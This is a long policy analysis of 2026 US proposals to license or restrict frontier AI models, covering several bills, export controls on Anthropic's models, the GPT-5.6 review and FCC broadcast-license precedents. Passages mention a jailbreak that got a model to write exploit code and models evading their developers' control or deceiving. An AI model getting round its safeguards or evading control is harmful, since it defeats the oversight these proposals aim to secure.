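After a bad assessment, the organization must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce only if it concludes that there is an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to do so, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's training, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

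Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several kinds of event, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". So a model with poor safeguards could fail its assessment and still stay on the market if no incident is foreseeable in the near future.

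An order against Larkfield would normally start with notice and a chance to fix the problem, though the Secretary could skip this step if the danger left no time. The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days. Larkfield has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. If Larkfield asked on day 3, the decision would be due by day 33, and the provisional order would lapse by day 45 unless a final order replaced it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

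The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, whereas the applicant has it in a license application. Courts could not review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims, so Larkfield might lose more than a month of business before a judge considered the evidence. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates one faces up to 10 years in prison.

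An order can set specified safeguards as conditions. For example, the Secretary might allow Larkfield to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. But the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has passed, so an order is poorly suited to imposing a lasting duty to fund research. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A later licensing law could still rest on other grounds, such as a company's persistent failure to follow its own safety framework.

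### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, 2026. A discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

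Critics of the draft call it publication licensing, but that label fits only if a developer needs an official's approval before publishing a model. Maloy's statement points in that direction, since she wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and wants an outside party to check the work. That duty would be a license to release if an agency had to accept the evidence first, but a disclosure requirement if a company could meet it by publishing its evidence and an auditor's opinion. The emergency power suggests that the sponsors expect at least some dangerous models to reach the market lawfully, but a full licensing regime would also need such a power for dangers that appear after approval.

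The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most clearly in how they treat state law. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a set of minimum protections that states could strengthen. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would probably also rule out a state license based on outside assessment, because its auditing category includes any requirement to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with training or release.

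Under the FRONTIER Act, California could perhaps still require Larkfield to spend a third of its research budget on safety, because a duty to spend is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. But the Act would probably prevent the state from making Larkfield publish how much it spends or hire an outside auditor to check. California could then verify the spending only through its own investigators, if at all. Under the SAFE AI Act as Jacobs describes it, a state could require both the minimum spending and the audit.

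### Other proposals in 2026

Senators of both parties were working on their own bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Stan reported four days later that, besides the power to block unsafe models, the negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. It could affect research spending indirectly, because a court might ask after an accident whether a reasonable developer would have studied the danger first, and only then would Larkfield learn how much research was enough.

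Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act sets the same thresholds but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some conduct that would be a crime if a person committed it, such as extortion. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

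Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in November that went further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period would regulate internal use, which S. 2938 does not.

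*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set safety standards that could become stricter but never looser. The government could also intervene when the standards were inadequate to address an imminent threat, subject to prompt court review.

The table compares these proposals with the three main bills. A dash marks a point that the published descriptions leave open.

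| Proposal | Trigger | Gate | Conditions | Term or renewal | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | model above 10^26 FLOP | no release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | hand over code, data and weights on request | program ends after 7 years unless renewed | at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | model above 10^26 FLOP; more duties for larger developers | registration for large developers; emergency orders | reports, safety framework, audits | yearly registration; 90-day final orders, renewable | up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaching an order |
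| SAFE AI Act | frontier models | emergency power to stop a model | safety framework, incident reports, transparency | — | civil penalties |
| Senate talks | — | power to block unsafe models | duty of care | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft | frontier models | power to block for imminent risk | periodic outside evaluation | — | — |
| Amodei's plan | frontier developers | power to block risky training; wait of 60–90 days before internal use | risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories | — | — |
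| ARI's blueprint | frontier developers | emergency power with court review | public frameworks that meet federal standards | standards can only rise | — |

Congress has enacted none of these bills. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking for comments on its text. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

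### Whether any of the bills requires safety research

Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to devote money, compute or staff time to safety research, or makes such research a condition of release or registration. The FRONTIER Act's spending test only sorts developers by size, and a developer could meet it without funding any safety research.

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office does not mention research spending in its announcement of the SAFE AI Act, though an announcement of that length would not list every clause. The reported terms of the Senate talks, Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan concern evaluation, blocking and state law. All of these proposals are meant to make developers manage the risks of their models with existing methods, but they let the companies decide how much to spend on finding better ones.

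Congress could most simply add a research condition to the FRONTIER Act through registration, which already applies to whole companies and must be renewed every year. An extra line in the disclosure statement could require Larkfield to report the share of its research budget that it spends on safety, and a further clause could make registration depend on a minimum share. The present penalty for operating without a current registration, $10,000 a day or $3.65 million a year, would be far too small to enforce that minimum. If Larkfield had a research budget of $1 billion and spent 9% of it on safety, raising the share to one third within the same budget would mean moving about $243 million out of capability research, so paying the fine would be much cheaper.

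The Under Secretary might try to require research without a new statute. Under the bill, that official must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, defined as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Requiring Larkfield's framework to describe its plans for research on known weaknesses would probably fit that definition, but requiring Larkfield to spend one third of its budget on research would be much harder to defend as a requirement for a protocol.

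Verification organizations could direct research money to identified problems, which a budget share does not do. If one found that Larkfield could not reliably detect deception by its models, it could recommend research on detection as a corrective action. But the Under Secretary's rules would determine how much force that recommendation carried. An auditor that looks for weaknesses in one company's safeguards also has little reason to recommend research that mainly benefits other companies, and the economic case for a floor depends on that shared benefit.

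### Entry barriers

Critics of licensing argue that it protects established companies from new competitors. Some of the cost of a license is the same for every applicant. If an application cost $20 million in testing, legal work and staff time, that would be 10% of a $200 million research budget but 0.2% of a $10 billion one.

Waiting adds to the cost. If Larkfield rented 30,000 chips at $2 an hour each and left them idle for 90 days while an agency reviewed its application to train, it would spend about $130 million, nearly the price of the training run. An established company could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, but a new entrant might have no customers. An agency could reduce this cost by accepting applications before a developer rents its chips and by committing to a deadline.

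Supporters can reply that a company able to pay for a training run above 10^26 FLOP is not small by ordinary standards. The FRONTIER Act also exempts smaller frontier developers from the audits and registration. The reply is weaker for S. 2938, which applies the same duties and minimum fine to every developer above the threshold. Smaller companies will reach that threshold as chips get cheaper.

Requiring developers to spend a share of their budget on safety research would disadvantage small developers less than a fixed application cost, because the amount scales with the budget. Spending one third of $200 million would burden a small developer roughly as much as spending one third of $10 billion would burden a large one. A newcomer could still find it harder to use the money well, because it would have to hire specialists from companies that already employ most of them. It might also be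 unable to do research that needs access to the most capable models if it has not yet built one.

### Capture by companies and by officials

Critics of Altman's 2023 proposal objected that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same objection to Amodei's plan in 2026. The usual argument is that leading companies ask for strict rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals cannot.

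Anthropic's leaked draft prompted the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and serves the company's business interests. He thinks the draft would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, and that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. A company can gain from strict rules that exclude competitors or from lenient ones that displace stricter laws, so a leading developer's support for a bill is little evidence of whether the bill is good. The bill's text is better evidence. Companies already in the market benefit from a high bar for government action combined with limits on state law, and also from an expensive approval process with no deadline.

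The FRONTIER Act's auditors could be captured by the companies they assess, because a very large developer chooses its own verification organization and would presumably pay it. Probably only a handful of companies are big enough to need one, so an organization that lost a single client might lose a large part of its income. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding, and a yearly report on the market by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The threat of revocation gives organizations a reason to report weaknesses, but the bill also protects them from lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. Alternatively, the Under Secretary could assign organizations to developers and pay them from a fee on the industry.

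Officials can also misuse a license. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* bases its case for mandatory vetting partly on the federal government's uneven treatment of two models in 2026. The government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and later lifted them without explaining its decision, but it responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. Third Way asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after falling out with it, and argues that nobody can trust a safety decision that depends on a company's relations with the White House.

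A statute with published criteria, written reasons and court review would make that kind of favoritism easier to expose, but would not remove the opportunity for it. An official who must approve every model has leverage over far more developers than one who must prove an imminent danger. A research spending condition could reduce this discretion if the law set the share and defined what counted toward it. If officials could decide case by case whether a project was safety research, the condition would give them another way to reward or punish a company.

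### Open-weight models

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Licensing is especially restrictive for this practice because the developer cannot see how people use the copies and cannot update or withdraw them. A developer whose license required it to monitor use or recall a dangerous model could not publish the weights. Publication helps safety research, since outside scientists can study the inside of a model without its developer's permission.

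The same features strengthen the case for a decision before release. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It would not bind someone with no connection to them who had already downloaded the weights. The order also covers modified versions of the model, but that does little if it doesn't bind the people who made them. Blocking an open-weight model after release is therefore too late, and the bill's main safeguard before release is the developer's own published risk assessment.

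S. 2938 deals with open-weight models more directly. Its definition of deployment includes "releasing an open-source" system, so a developer would have to join the testing program before publishing the weights, though it could still publish them after a bad result. The bill may also burden later users of the model, because it treats anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce as a developer. A small company that adapted a published model and sold the result might have to join the program itself or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Exempting modifications below a certain amount of compute would remove most of this burden.

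The Romney group's graduated license offered a compromise by allowing open publication of models that evaluators judged to be low-risk. Its weakness is that the judgment would have to hold for every later modification. Someone might remove the safeguards or train the model further on dangerous material, so evaluators would have to test what a skilled attacker could turn it into. A US license also would not stop a developer abroad from publishing weights that Americans could download, so strict rules for domestic developers might shift users toward foreign open-weight models. Those rules would still keep the most capable American models from spreading without review, which matters more the further those models are ahead of foreign ones.

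## How the executive branch controlled model releases in 2026

While Congress debated its bills, the Trump administration began using its existing powers to influence model releases. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials who had opposed AI regulation began to talk about reviewing models before release. According to Tech Policy Press, some of them publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

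### Executive Order 14409

President Trump withdrew a first draft of an executive order on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold back US companies against Chinese competitors. That draft would have asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary review.

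The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test, which measures how good a model is at hacking, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Coverage therefore depends on a secret capability score rather than a compute threshold. Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners rather than the public release. If Larkfield gave the government access on March 1, its partners could have the model by March 31, but the order doesn't limit how long the public would then wait.

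Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could already require export licenses, and it did so ten days later.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

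Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

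The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters about chip exports to China and does not publish them, but had never issued one this broad.

Its legal basis was also new. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of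 cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress would grant the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

The danger was also disputed. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government published no evidence of its own. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) leaves open whether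 the controls were wise but objects that Anthropic got no due process.

The controls ended in two stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

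Lutnick attached terms to the withdrawal. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that, according to his letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic could sell its models again, but no other developer is known to have accepted such terms.

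### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

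OpenAI began a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on June 26 with around 20 companies. Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only gave notice. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default.

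Further tests followed at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the source's description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide on releases.

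Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Without knowing what changed, outsiders cannot tell whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer, and other developers cannot use it to learn what to fix before their own reviews.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. The order had classified the test and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the framework would be shared with everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies invited to a White House meeting could read it but not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

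Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source told Axios, for *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), that the definition amounts to telling companies they know when they are making a new frontier model. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with logs of who uses it, and various officials take part rather than a single agency.

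The framework excludes open-weight models, although a review before release would be most valuable for them if they became as capable as closed models.

In an August letter, senators criticized the "black-box process" and argued that customers who feared suddenly losing access to American models might adopt Chinese ones, and that reviewing frontier models properly requires a statute (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also noted, according to CyberScoop, that a Chinese laboratory's share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. Other news could have caused that rise. On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to release the text of the White House AI framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require early access 21 days before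 release, but not the government's approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord. It provides for four layers of frontier model oversight, including internal monitoring, independent audits and a role for company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

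The accord covers how a company supervises itself and does not require approval of individual releases, so it is less like a license than the summer reviews were.

### The argument that this is de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the steps from June to August together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Its main evidence is the order of events. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market on June 12, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a limited release that it did not want. The paper argues that a developer cannot freely refuse a government request after seeing what happened to a rival. The administration replies that testing and meetings are voluntary and that companies decide when to release.

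In practice, a developer needs a license if it cannot lawfully go ahead until an official approves. By that test, Anthropic needed one from June 12 to June 30, at least for foreign users, unless a court were to find the directive invalid. OpenAI did not need one, because no law or order barred it from releasing GPT-5.6. The administration's account is therefore correct about OpenAI's legal position but does not fit Anthropic's.

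It is harder to establish whether OpenAI had a real choice. A source told Axios that the company was already working with the administration before June 12, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. This weakens the claim that OpenAI cooperated only out of fear. But the company accepted a delay it disliked just after a competitor had lost its best models overnight, and the government could have sent it a similar letter. "De facto licensing" describes the position of a company with a model that capable fairly well, but two cases within a month don't establish that every later release needed clearance.

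The Center for American Progress also says the export controls starkly contradict the June order, and the White House official cited the same order as barring mandatory licensing. Both read too much into section 3(c), which doesn't forbid licensing under other laws or protect a company from it.

### What a licensing statute would add

The table sets the export controls and the voluntary review against the five parts of a license regime.

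| Part | Export controls on Anthropic | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| When a license is required | private letter naming two models | no legal requirement; classified test decides which models are covered |
| Application | negotiation, with no published standard | access for up to 30 days, with no published pass mark |
| Conditions | commitments known from the company and press reports | unpublished; OpenAI's changes unknown |
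| Renewal | no fixed term; the requirement can return | no term |
| Sanction | export penalties; a new license requirement | none in the order, but export controls remain possible |

The largest gap is the lack of published criteria. Larkfield can estimate its training compute before a run, but it cannot run a classified NSA test on its own model. It can ask the government for an answer, but its competitors and the public cannot check that officials treat similar models alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but secrecy would make such favoritism hard to detect. The same danger arises when officials use broadcast licenses for political ends.

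Anthropic also lacks a fixed term that would tell it how long it can normally operate, since Lutnick's reservation has no end date.

A licensing agency would also normally record what the applicant submitted, what the agency found and the reasons for its decision. A court needs that record to review the decision. The 2026 process left only fragments of one, such as a blog post and the parts of a letter that Reuters saw.

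Appeals are also difficult because a company that agrees to an informal request has no formal decision to challenge, and section 5(c) of the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over the export controls because they were formal, but the department withdrew them after 18 days, so a court may have nothing to overturn.

### An informal duty to fund research

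One of Anthropic's commitments resembles a condition requiring research. When the controls ended, in what it called an expanded collaboration, the company promised to dedicate teams to research on priorities it shares with the government and to provide "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". The reported terms of Lutnick's letter don't mention compute, so it is unclear whether the department could reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic provided too little.

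The size of the allocation is also unknown. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of over 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks as part of its own safety work on GPT-5.6. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, that is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.3% of a training run at the 10^26 threshold. A "significant" allocation could be that small or many times larger.

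Officials could press for much more in the same way. Suppose they told Larkfield that its next review would go faster if it moved 20% of its research compute to safety. Larkfield might agree within days, without any vote in Congress. But its competitors would not know about the deal, and if they had made no similar promise, Larkfield would fall behind them. A floor for all developers is meant to solve this problem. Larkfield would also have no order to contest if it thought 20% was excessive.

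Outsiders also could not audit the result, so Larkfield might relabel ordinary product testing as safety research unnoticed. Officials could also steer the compute toward their own concerns, which in 2026 were mainly hacking and jailbreaks, and away from problems such as detecting deception by models. The accord's independent auditors could check a company's research share if their task included it, but the public would learn their findings only if the companies or the government published them.

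## What broadcast licenses require and how renewal works

Radio and television stations need a federal license, which the law has tied to the public interest since 1927. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued these licenses since 1934, and it reviews how a station has served the public each time its license comes up for renewal. It has used published numbers to help decide which stations could renew without a closer look. The closest US precedents for a minimum safety research requirement are the FCC's guidelines for non-entertainment programs in the 1970s and for children's educational programs since 1996. Both sets of guidelines measured airtime, whereas some foreign regulators set spending quotas.

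### The bargain in the Communications Act

Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station gets exclusive use of a channel for a fixed term, now at most eight years. It pays no rent for the channel, although the FCC charges fees and has auctioned most new commercial licenses since the late 1990s. In return, the station must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Under *47 U.S.C. § 309*, the FCC must grant an application if it finds that doing so would meet that standard.

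Congress did not define the phrase. The D.C. Circuit (1983), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to the FCC, traced how judges have treated it. In 1940 the Supreme Court called it "a supple instrument" for an expert agency, and in 1943 it rejected the argument that the phrase was too vague to be law. The Court has upheld programming duties partly because channels are scarce, which is hard to apply to AI.

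The FCC filled the gap with policy. According to the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters' *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, federal oversight has aimed to help the industry grow and to make it serve the public's educational and informational needs. In 1960 the FCC listed 14 kinds of programming that a station would usually need, including news, religion, farming, children's programs and service to minority groups. The list didn't include amounts, so a station could not tell how much news was enough.

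### The renewal test

Congress rewrote the renewal test in 1996. Under section 309(k) of the Act, the FCC must renew a license if the station has served the public interest during its last term, the owner has committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules, and any lesser violations do not form a pattern of abuse.

If a station fails any of these tests, the FCC can renew its license for a shorter term, renew it with conditions, or refuse. It can refuse only after offering a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a lighter penalty.

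A station normally applies about four months before its license expires, and opponents then have three months to file a petition to deny. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* requires the FCC to grant the renewal if it finds no substantial dispute about the facts and the station meets the test. The FCC must also briefly explain why it rejected the petition. The old license stays in force while the FCC decides, so delay alone does not take a station off the air.

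Before 1996, a rival could also apply for the channel, and the FCC had to decide which company would serve the public better. It never settled on a standard. In 1951 it renewed the license of WBAL in Baltimore, crediting the station for improvements made during the hearing. In 1969 it took a Boston channel from WHDH, whose schedule had been more than 21% local live programming, and gave it to a newcomer. Section 309(k) now forbids the FCC to consider whether someone else would do better. That gives stations more security, but they no longer have to outperform a challenger to keep their licenses.

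### Program percentages in the 1970s

By the late 1970s the FCC licensed more than 9,000 stations on three-year terms, so about 3,000 came up for renewal each year. The commissioners could not study them all, so they left routine cases to the staff and used percentages to help define "routine".

An internal list from 1961 had already barred FCC staff from acting on applications that proposed, for example, less than 5% local live programming or more than 90% network programming. The FCC's *Amendment of Part O of the Commission's Rules* (1973) replaced it with a published set of limits. The main limit concerned non-entertainment programming, which meant everything except entertainment and sports, including news and public affairs. In 1976 the FCC added separate television figures for local and informational programs, and exempted independent UHF stations, which were harder to receive and usually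 poorer.

| Type of station | Non-entertainment | Local | Informational (news and public affairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM radio, from 1973 | 8% | none | none |
| FM radio, from 1973 | 6% | none | none |
| Television, from 1973 | 10% | none | none |
| Television except UHF independents, from 1976 | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The percentages were processing guidelines, not legal minimums. A television station on the air for 18 hours a day broadcast 126 hours a week, so it needed 12.6 hours of non-entertainment programs to meet the 10 percent guideline. If it met the guideline and raised no other problem, the staff could renew its license. If it offered 11 hours, it broke no rule, but the staff had to send its application to the full Commission, which could still renew the license.

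The staff also had to refer any station whose programs differed substantially from what it had promised in its last application. A station that met the 10% guideline could therefore still be referred if it had promised 20%.

Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented from the 1973 order. He approved of delegating decisions, but complained that the staff would send the commissioners only a quarterly statistical summary and a note on trends. He thought the commissioners needed to know what was happening in the industry, measured against stated goals. If they saw only the exceptions, they would have little evidence on whether the percentages were set at the right level.

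The FCC also limited the role of program percentages. In 1977 it declined to set them for television renewals that a rival contested, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *National Black Media Coalition and Committee for Open Media*. A percentage that guaranteed victory over a rival would have helped a station far more than one that only spared it a review.

### Why the FCC repealed the percentages

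The FCC dropped the radio guidelines first. Its *Inquiry and Proposed Rulemaking; Deregulation of Radio* (1979) proposed eliminating or changing them and drew over 20,000 comments. In *Deregulation of Radio* (1981), a statement he made as an FCC commissioner, Quello welcomed the end of what he called "quotas".

The FCC considered relying on the market alone but decided this could produce too little non-entertainment programming and might conflict with the Act, which requires a finding about each station. It kept each station's "bedrock obligation" to discuss issues that concern the local community. A station could meet this obligation with any kind of program and could consider what other nearby stations offered.

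In 1983 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal, "with several serious reservations". It sent back one part, the abolition of program logs, because the FCC had not properly considered how useful the logs would be under the new system. The FCC had planned to rely on a yearly list of five to ten local issues with examples of programs about them, which could not show how much programming a station broadcast on those issues.

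Television followed in 1984, and this time the FCC had data on what stations aired. According to its order in the Federal Register, from 1973 to 1979 commercial stations gave an average of 13.7% of their time to informational programs, 10.3% to local programs and 24.3% to non-entertainment programs overall. All three averages were more than double the guidelines. The FCC concluded that audiences and advertisers were leading stations to air these programs without its intervention.

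It then compared the independent UHF stations before and after their exemption in 1976.

| Share of airtime, UHF independents | 1973–75 | 1977–79 |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Local | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Total non-entertainment | 22% | 32.9% |

Independent VHF stations, which the guidelines still covered, cut their local programs from 17.4% to 14.6%, a larger drop than at the exempt stations, so the exemption may not have caused the decline. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the FCC suggested. The 1973 order had no separate figures for local or informational programs, so in 1976 the exempt stations avoided two new guidelines and were freed from only one old one, the 10% for total non-entertainment programs, which they had already been exceeding by more than double.

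A third study looked at stations in 1980 and adjusted for market size, competition, revenue and network affiliation. It found that the guidelines had no effect on informational programs but accounted for about two percentage points of the airtime given to local programs. The FCC was not concerned, because the average would still be above 5% without the guidelines. But local programs took up about 9.5% of airtime that year, so two points was roughly a fifth of local programming. This is the best evidence that the guidelines changed anything, but stations were cutting local programs even while the guidelines were in force. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade group, found that local programming fell from 11.3% of airtime in 1978 to 8.9% in 1983.

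Averages also hide the stations for which a minimum matters most. The FCC's own figures showed that some stations fell below the guidelines. The agency replied that other stations in the same town made up for the shortfall, which is reasonable if viewers can change channels.

The order gave reasons besides the data. Stations had to keep detailed logs and survey local needs, and the FCC thought these costs unjustified if the market determined what stations aired. It also worried that the government was interfering with editorial choices protected by the First Amendment. Finally, it considered hours a poor measure of service. The FCC said that a station that devotes 3% of its week to local issues when many people are watching might serve its community better than one that devotes 6% to programs on other subjects when few people are watching.

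### Three hours a week for children

In 1984, the FCC refused to set a numerical guideline for children's programs and dropped its guidelines for other types of programming. Campaigners argued that it had not properly considered a flexible processing guideline, but the court in *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* found the decision within the agency's discretion.

Congress then passed the Children's Television Act of 1990, which requires the FCC to consider at renewal whether a television station has served children's educational needs, including with programs designed for that purpose. Neither the Act nor the FCC's first rules set a minimum amount of such programming. In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined what stations were claiming as educational. One station had listed *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family in the future, saying it taught children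 about life in the 21st century.

In 1996 the FCC adopted a guideline of three hours a week of children's educational programming. To count, a program had to have children's education as a significant purpose, last at least 30 minutes, run every week at a regular time between 7 am and 10 pm, and carry a label identifying it as educational. The station also had to describe each program's educational aim in a public report. If a station averaged three hours a week over six months, FCC staff could approve this part of its renewal. A station that fell somewhat short could still get staff approval if its specials, short items and other programs showed an equivalent commitment. Any other station had to persuade the full Commission.

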